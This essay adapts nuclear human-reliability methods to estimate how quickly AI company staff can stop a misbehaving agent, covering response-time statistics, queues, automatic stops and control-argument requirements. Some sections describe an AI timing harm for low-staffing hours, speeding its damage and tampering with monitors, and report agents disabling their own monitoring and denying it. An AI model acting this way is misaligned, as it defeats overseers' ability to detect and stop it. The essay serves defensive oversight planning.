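To calculate Pt, an analyst needs to know how response times vary around the typical one. Analysts usually assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Lognormal times are never negative, and a response is as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it. The curve therefore has a long tail of slow responses. A group at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared several curves with the times that control-room crews had taken in experiments, and the lognormal fitted best.

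The error factor describes how long the tail is by dividing the 95th percentile by the median. If half of all responses take less than 30 minutes and 95% take less than 60, the error factor is two. The NRC offers a default of 1.585, based on actions inside nuclear control rooms, and cautions that times outside the control room may vary more.

Later analysis suggests that the default error factor can be much too low. Chang, of the NRC, reports that error factors in one set of experiments reached six. Times varied most for short tasks, such as those under 20 minutes, and a factor of two seemed a reasonable upper limit for long tasks. He calls for more analysis before these figures become guidance.

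All these figures describe people who train together for the emergencies they handle. An AI company's on-call engineer may be handling the first serious incident of their career. In CISA's August 2026 results, the only comparable times from a security team are the 2, 10 and 20 minutes that a water organization took to quarantine three computers. Fitting a lognormal curve to these times gives an error factor of about seven. Three measurements are far too few for a dependable estimate, and the three intrusions may not have been equally hard to handle. Still, a tenfold spread would be very surprising if the true error factor were two.

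The lognormal curve also fits some organizations' response times poorly. If staff respond in four minutes when they hear the alert and in 40 when they don't, their times form two clusters with little in between. For such cases, the NRC lets analysts enter five percentiles directly instead of fitting a standard curve. Any curve of response times assumes that somebody responds eventually, so a company has to leave out alerts that nobody ever acts on and count them as failures of detection or decision.

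### A worked example

Every input in this example is invented. An agent begins copying customer records, and the harm is complete after 60 minutes. When the company detects the copying and decides to stop it, the median time from the first copied record to a confirmed stop is 30 minutes. The company therefore has exactly the margin that the NRC's experts recommended.

With lognormal response times, the chance of being late is

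1 − Φ(1.645 × ln(time available ÷ median) ÷ ln(error factor))

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an error factor of two, the expression in brackets is 1.645 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2 = 1.645. About 95% of the curve lies below that value, so the company is late 5% of the time. For an error factor of six, the expression is 1.645 × ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 0.64, and the company is late about 26% of the time.

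The next table gives the chance of taking more than 60 minutes for other medians.

| Median response time | Error factor 2 | Error factor 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 26% |
| 45 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |

If a company has 60 minutes to act and its median response time is 60 minutes, it will be late half the time, whatever its error factor. If it believes its median is 30 minutes, with an error factor of two, it will expect to be late only one time in 20. Underestimating the median can therefore make the actual risk ten times higher than the company thinks.

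The spread of response times matters as much as the median. If the error factor is six, halving the median from 30 minutes to 15 still leaves the company late 10% of the time. If the median stays at 30 minutes but the error factor falls to two, the company is late 5% of the time. Giving a backup engineer the authority to act when nobody answers the first page might help more than a faster switch, because it shortens the slowest responses.

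Being on time helps only if the company sees the harmful activity and decides correctly. The NRC's formula has no separate term for coverage, so an AI company has to add one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that monitoring covers the activity, a 90% chance that the monitor then detects the harm, and a 90% chance that staff then make the right decision. With an error factor of six, the chance of stopping the agent in time is

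0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.74 = 0.54.

| Response time | Chance of being on time | Chance of stopping the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 100% | 73% |
| Median 30 minutes, error factor 2 | 95% | 69% |
| Median 30 minutes, error factor 6 | 74% | 54% |
| Median 60 minutes | 50% | 36% |

A company with these figures would fail to prevent the harm in nearly half of all cases, even though it could truthfully say that it usually stops agents in half an hour, that it has twice the time it needs, and that each of its other safeguards works 90% of the time. Even an instant response would leave a 27% chance of failure, so a company that is already fairly fast gains more from improving its coverage, detection and decisions than from getting faster.

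### Time available is uncertain too

The example treats the 60 minutes as fixed, but nobody knows exactly how long an agent will take to do its damage. It may find the records at once or spend an hour looking for the right password. The NRC warns that using a single value for the time available makes the chance of being late look too small.

In an NRC example, a task takes a median of 20 minutes, with a 95th percentile of 24, and people typically have 30 minutes to do it. If the time available is always 30 minutes, they are late 0.013% of the time. If it varies, with a 95th percentile of 35 minutes, they are late 0.29% of the time, or about 22 times as often. Replacing the lognormal curve for the time available with another common curve that has the same median and 95th percentile raises the figure to 2.5%. A very small calculated probability may therefore depend mostly on which curve the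 analyst picked.

In the invented AI example, suppose the time available is uncertain, with a median of 60 minutes and an error factor of two, and doesn't depend on how fast people respond. If response times also have an error factor of two, this uncertainty raises the chance of being late from 5% to 12%. If their error factor is six, the chance rises only from 26% to 28%, because response times already vary so much. Better knowledge of the time available therefore helps a company most when its response times are predictable.

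*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) also warns that using single values for response times can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis* (Suh, Kim and Park, 2020) applies the idea to severe nuclear accidents, where one team chooses a strategy, another carries it out, and someone then checks that it worked. Even when the average time available is much longer than the average response time, a slow response can coincide with a fast accident.

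Suh and colleagues had to combine the times of several steps, but the medians of lognormal times don't add up to the median of the total. Suppose diagnosis, decision and shutdown each have a median of ten minutes and an error factor of six, and vary independently. The median total is roughly 40 minutes, not 30, because at least one step is often slow. A company that times each step in a separate drill and adds up the typical results will underestimate the total, even if every measurement is correct. There is no exact formula for the sum, so Suh and colleagues simulated it by drawing many random times for each step.

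### When one cause affects several steps

Multiplying the chances that each step succeeds assumes that a failure in one step doesn't make failure in another more likely. But a tired night shift may both misjudge alerts and respond slowly, and a network failure may both delay the monitor and stop engineers from logging in. According to Chang, one human failure can lead to another when the two tasks involve the same system, happen close together in time, or share people, a location or a procedure. Most of these conditions could apply to a single incident at an AI company.

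Shared causes do not always make the average result worse. Suppose conditions are ordinary 90% of the time and bad the other 10%. Coverage, detection and decision each succeed 96% of the time in ordinary conditions and 36% of the time in bad ones. Each then succeeds 90% of the time on average, as in the worked example.

| Conditions | Chance that all three succeed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% |
| Bad | 5% |
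| Average over both | 80% |
| Simple product of the three averages | 73% |

The average is higher than the simple product because the failures tend to happen together, and a response that fails at several steps is still only one failed response. But in bad conditions the company has almost no protection, and readers can't tell that from either the 73% or the 80%.

A second reviewer helps much less than a company expects if the same conditions cause both reviewers to miss attacks. If two reviewers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. If each misses 4% in ordinary conditions and 64% in bad ones, which occur 10% of the time, each still misses 10% on average, but about 4% of attacks get past both. Putting the reviewers in different places, with different tools and working hours, would make them less likely to miss the same attacks.

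### Queues and simultaneous incidents

Response times also depend on how many other alerts are waiting. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, alerts arrive at random, one person deals with them in order, and the average time until an alert is finished is

handling time ÷ (1 − share of time the person is busy).

Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes per alert on average. If 15 alerts arrive in a typical five-hour period, the engineer is busy half the time, and an alert takes 20 minutes on average from arrival to completion. If 27 arrive, which is 80% more, the engineer is busy 90% of the time and the average rises fivefold to 100 minutes.

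A drill with one alert on a quiet day measures the ten minutes but not the wait in the queue. False alarms lengthen the queue just as real ones do, and requests for help can surge, as Waymo found during the San Francisco blackout. The NRC lists simultaneous events that need the same staff as one of the conditions that can change the time required. To use its method, an AI company would need to make separate estimates for quiet and busy periods, or simulate the queue.

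Sorting alerts by urgency can keep a serious one from waiting behind trivial ones, but only if the software classifies it as serious. An attack that first looks like a routine fault will wait as long as one. Sorting also doesn't help when many agents go wrong at the same time and every alert is urgent. In that case, the time to stop the last agent matters more than the time to handle a typical alert.

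### An opponent that can choose its moment

Human reliability analysis deals with accidents, which happen at bad times only by chance. An AI that is trying to cause harm could look for a time when few people are working, a monitor is down or the queue is already long. In the example with ordinary and bad conditions, it would face the 5% protection rather than the 80% average. Calendars, staff messages and the AI's own experience of when people reply could help it choose.

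An agent that notices an investigation could also reduce the time available by copying the most valuable records first or starting several copies at once. Suppose the company's median response time is still 30 minutes during the day but 60 at night, and an agent acting at night needs only 30 minutes instead of 60. With an error factor of two, the chance that the company responds too late rises from 5% to 95%. With an error factor of six, it rises from 26% to 74%.

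Nuclear analysts face a milder version of this problem. A reactor's operators can change how much time they have left, for example by adjusting the flow of water. Chang suggests that simulating how people and plant affect each other may handle this better than separate curves for the time needed and the time available, and treats fixed values for the time available as a stopgap. The case for simulation is stronger when the other side can react on purpose.

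Not every harmful agent will plan this way. One that breaks rules while trying to finish its task has no particular reason to prefer a Sunday, so an average over ordinary conditions is a fair estimate for that kind of failure. When the AI might be working against the company, the nuclear experts' approach to fires is a better model. They wanted plants to assume the worst reasonable case, in which the fire starts where it would disable the equipment soonest and the workers are as far away as they might plausibly be. An AI company could likewise calculate the chance that people act in time during the least-staffed hour of the week.

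### What AI companies would need to measure

The formulas carry over to AI oversight more easily than the nuclear numbers do. The NRC says that another version of its method assumes control-room crews who have trained together in fixed teams. Even in nuclear power, according to Chang, there is little data on how long tasks take outside control rooms or on how the time available varies.

Coverage and detection are the easiest inputs in the worked example to find for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some coverage figures, and both have tested how often their monitors flag staged attacks, though staged attacks may be easier to spot than real ones.

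The chance that staff decide correctly is harder to estimate. Anthropic's experiment measured whether users refused a dangerous command, not whether a security team stops an agent after an alert. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let the evaluation continue is a real failure of this kind, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such failures happen.

Suitable data on response times are also lacking. OpenAI's published timeline of the July 19 response covers only one incident, which isn't enough to estimate a median, let alone an error factor. ISACA's survey collected opinions rather than measured times. To estimate how often the slowest responses occur, a company would need dozens of timed drills and incidents, including those in which nobody responded.

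The time available may be the least certain input, because it depends on what the agent is trying to do and how capable it is. A red team could measure how long a current model takes to steal a set of records, but the next model may be faster. The links between steps are also hard to measure from ordinary operations, since a company may see bad conditions only a few times a year.

Until it has measurements, a company can ask its staff for estimates. The NRC suggests questions such as what share of crews would finish within 30 minutes, and what share within 40. If the answers are 50% and 95%, the error factor is 40 ÷ 30, or about 1.3. But people may underestimate their slow cases even more than their typical ones. Most of the students whom Buehler, Griffin and Ross questioned missed even the dates they were 99% sure they would meet. An error factor based on opinion is therefore likely to be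 too small, which makes the calculated chance of being late too small.

A company that is unsure of its estimates can try a range of values to see how much the uncertainty matters. In the invented example, suppose coverage, detection and decision could each be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and the error factor anywhere from two to six. If the median stays at 30 minutes, the chance of stopping the harm is between 38% and 81%. Most of that range comes from the three percentages, so this company would learn more from planting staged attacks among its real alerts than from timing its off switch again.

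## When a safety argument may count on people

Few AI companies have enough timed incidents to calculate how often their staff would respond too late, but they still have to decide how far a control argument can rely on those staff. They could count only the response times they have measured in unannounced tests. They could assume that people achieve nothing in the first minutes of an emergency. They could have the AI stopped automatically and let people decide whether to restart it, or limit the AI so that it would take longer to cause harm. They could also combine these approaches.

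### Counting only tested responses

An unannounced test of the whole response chain measures its speed instead of relying on opinions, and includes the delays that a scheduled drill leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faulted a plant for lacking that kind of evidence. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the Salem plant changed the way its operators would switch emergency cooling pumps to another water source after a leak. The change gave them less time, and the plant assumed they would have 11.3 minutes.

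Salem had tested its crews, but not in the hardest case, in which a valve fails to close automatically. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the tests left out the extra steps operators would then have to take. Its analysis also ignored mistakes that could slow the operators down. An AI company would have a similar gap in its evidence if it tested its staff only with an agent that leaves its logs intact.

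A few successful tests prove little. If staff stop the agent in time in all of n tests, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Tests, all successful | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A company that ran one test a month would need almost five years to complete 59 tests, and its agents would have changed completely by then. The formula is also valid only if real emergencies resemble the tests.

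Surprise tests disrupt operations, and Hawaii's false missile alert shows that somebody may mistake one for a real emergency. Using a harmless test agent reduces that danger, but stopping one doesn't show whether staff would shut down a service that customers depend on. Frequent tests might also lead engineers to assume that a page at midnight is probably a test. Automated checks can do some of the testing. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, which would let it reserve surprise tests for the steps that people perform.

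### No credit in the first minutes

A nuclear safety analysis "credits" an action when it assumes that the action will happen. The 1994 edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, allows an analysis to credit operators only if the plant's design gives them a minimum amount of time to respond. Otherwise, the action has to be automatic.

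*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the minimum times, which are longer for rarer events. In the table, n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch, that an action requires.

| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
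| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

These figures come from simulator measurements of trained crews, so they don't apply to an engineer on call at an AI company. The standard also covers only events in which the reactor has already shut itself down automatically, so the most urgent step is over and operators can take 26 minutes. An AI company that assumed its staff would do nothing useful for the first 26 minutes would similarly need something else to prevent the harm during that time.

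The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a simpler rule. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after an emergency begins. ONR acknowledges that it did not base this figure on an analysis of how long operators need. It reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes early in an emergency, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. Operators may still act sooner if that would help, but they must not be able to switch off a safety system that is working correctly.

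A fixed period is useful because designers can't shorten it with an optimistic estimate. Boeing avoided adding a second sensor partly by assuming that pilots would react in four seconds, an assumption that a rule like ONR's would have prohibited.

The starting point of the period matters as much as its length. ONR starts the 30 minutes when operators receive the warning, whereas the association of western European nuclear regulators starts them at the event. If an AI monitor takes 25 minutes to raise an alert, a safety argument can't count on people until minute 55 under ONR's version. Under the other version it can count on them from minute 30, when they have had five minutes to respond.

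Lee and colleagues, who worked for a Korean company that designs nuclear plants, argue that a fixed 30-minute wait before counting on operators is too cautious. For one kind of pipe break, safety analyses of Korean plants did not count on operators to act until 30 minutes had passed, while the US regulator allowed this after ten minutes at the American plant on which they were modeled. Assuming a later response makes the calculated accident worse and reduces the plant's safety margin on paper.

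In 1995, the NRC's independent advisers opposed using the ANS standard to decide when operators could act in place of automatic controls, because they could not review its technical basis. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without a new requirement, citing better training and emergency procedures. The current edition of the standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time that manual actions take.

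ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm may get credit for responding in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already at the controls and the right action is always to stop. Someone watching a single agent with a stop key at hand is in a similar position, if they are really watching, but an on-call engineer who has to work out what hundreds of agents are doing is not.

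Even after the fixed period ends, ONR expects the plant to show that operators can finish in time. On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation runs, so a safety argument that assumed they would stop the runs shortly after minute 30 would have been badly wrong.

### Automatic stops and human restarts

If software stops the agent and people only decide whether to restart it, they can make the difficult judgment without a deadline.

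Nuclear engineers have long expected automatic controls to be more reliable than people. In a 1982 analysis described in *Item B-17*, the NRC assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 uses, and that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These figures are assumptions, but they favor giving people the later decisions.

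AI monitors are far less reliable than that. The classifier in Anthropic's coding tool misses 17% of dangerous actions, though it caught far more than the company's paid testers did. An automatic stop can therefore be clearly better than human approval and still not be enough by itself to support a control argument.

People can also stop an agent before they understand the problem. Workers at nuclear plants take what the NRC calls preventive actions as soon as they confirm a fire, without waiting to see what it has damaged. A company could likewise tell its on-call staff to pause any agent that appears to have left its test environment and investigate afterwards. The delay before the stop would then no longer include diagnosis, though someone would still have to answer the alert.

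### What the new company rules leave untimed

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted several of these ideas. OpenAI's time limits cover training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Anthropic applies its rules to its own tests and asks outside organizations to follow similar rules when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

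| Rule | Step it shortens | What has no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity | The end of detection | The time before the activity surfaces |
| OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Diagnosis and decision | Less severe alerts |
| OpenAI is building automatic termination of evaluations when nobody answers | Acknowledgement | The wait, described only as "a short period of time" |
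| OpenAI's Control Room halts output within 35 seconds | Shutdown | Everything before the decision, and verification |
| Anthropic's classifier blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person | Every step up to shutdown, if it recognizes the attempt | Attempts it misses, and the human review afterwards |
| Anthropic asks outside testers to end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope | Decision and shutdown | How soon the monitor must notice |

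Control Room handles the step that was already among the easiest to speed up. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), a monitor sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request if it has been revoked. The 35-second delay occurs because a stored copy of the permissions takes time to update. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

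If OpenAI's staff used the full 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 to investigate, making shutdown instant would save only 35 seconds of the roughly one hour between the activity surfacing and the stop. Refusing further output also may not end a program the agent has already started on another computer, so someone still has to look for one.

The rule about pausing might have made more difference in June, when OpenAI's responders confirmed that an alert was real but let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if OpenAI rated the alert as severe. That rating is uncertain because the alert came from a network security tool, while the rule applies to the monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI is still developing the severity levels that would decide such cases.

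### False stops and failed monitors

Automatic stops interrupt harmless work, but a company can tolerate many of them if the harm is serious enough. If a false stop costs C and an attack that continues costs H, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds

C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose a false stop wastes $5,000 of work and a successful attack costs $1 million. Stopping makes sense if the chance of a successful attack is above about 0.5%, even though at that threshold there would be roughly 200 false stops for every one that prevents an attack.

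The people whose work keeps stopping may ask for a less sensitive monitor, because they lose the $5,000 each time while the benefit goes to the whole company or to outsiders. Each small reduction in sensitivity can look sensible. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags on training environments, after reviewers wrongly dismissed some valid flags. It would help to have people outside the affected team decide how sensitive the monitor should be, and to save an agent's progress so that a false stop costs less.

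Stopping can also do harm. One of Waymo's stalled cars blocked an ambulance, and an agent stopped halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. The company has to decide in advance how to stop each kind of work safely.

A monitor can share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. When both are language models from the same company, as at OpenAI, they might both accept the same faulty justification for an action. The agent may also interfere with the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

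Control Room protects against part of this problem. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests for output until Control Room is working again. But a monitor that is running normally and fails to recognize an attack never signals Control Room to stop anything. Limits that don't depend on judgment, such as blocking all outgoing network traffic by default, can still help then.

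If a model earns less reward whenever a monitor stops it, training may teach it to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the bad behavior. Before using its classifier in training, Anthropic modified it to reduce this incentive. The company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August, pending human review.

### Limiting the AI so that people have time

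The remaining option is to increase the time available. In the invented example of an agent copying customer records, a company with a median response time of 30 minutes and an error factor of six was late 26% of the time. If it cut the copying speed to a quarter, the harm would take four hours instead of one, and the company would be late about 3% of the time with the same response times. Such a limit works even if nobody has recognized the agent as dangerous, but only if the agent can't find a faster route.

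Restricting access can have a similar effect. OpenAI is removing outside network access across its research systems and allowing exceptions case by case. Anthropic wants cybersecurity tests to run without internet access by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs access, Anthropic will work with the outside tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that exceed their scope. That makes the agent's freedom depend on the quality of oversight, as a control argument should.

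Companies can also slow down development. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and people had to resolve every flag. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them and restored those only after repairs. After OpenAI's incidents, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had slowed some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to help test safeguards.

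A pause in training gives a company more time to repair its monitors and rehearse its response before a more capable model arrives, but it doesn't give staff more time to act once an agent has escaped. Limits on a running agent do give staff more time in an emergency, but they make the agent less useful every day. A company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to relax these limits after a few quiet months. Limits also can't help with harms that take a single action, such as sending a confidential email. Those actions need a check before the agent takes them.

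### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. "High-risk" refers mainly to particular uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, so an agent doing a company's own AI research would not usually qualify. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone it until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

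Organizations that use a high-risk system will also have to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. The Act does not specify how many minutes or hours they have to do so. The deadlines in current AI laws are for reporting incidents to the authorities.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |
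| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | January 2027 |

None of these rules sets a maximum time for stopping an AI system. The reporting deadlines start only once the company knows about the incident, so a company that detects incidents slowly can report them later. Anthropic's April incidents went unnoticed until late July, so no deadline would have started before then, even if all three laws had applied.

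California also requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This could lead a company to disclose its response times, but the law doesn't require it to measure them.

### What a control argument should state

A control argument that relies on people should state:

- **The harm and the time available.** It should give the shortest plausible time, measured from the first harmful act, and explain what prevents the harm before people can respond.
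- **Who or what performs each step.** It should separate the steps that software completes from those that wait for a person.
- **Which activity is outside coverage.** It should report this for each type of deployment, along with the share of staged attacks that reach and persuade a reviewer, as GovAI recommends.
- **How the company measured response time.** It should give the number of unannounced tests, when they took place, the slowest results and every test in which nobody responded.
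- **The chance of failure.** It should include both late responses and wrong decisions, calculated for the least-staffed hours if the AI might choose its moment.
- **What happens when nobody answers.** It should give the exact wait before an automatic stop and say what the stop leaves running.
- **Who can stop and restart the system.** It should name the roles that can act without asking anyone, and those that can change the monitor's sensitivity.
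- **When the evidence expires.** A new model, new tools or a large increase in the number of agents should require new tests.
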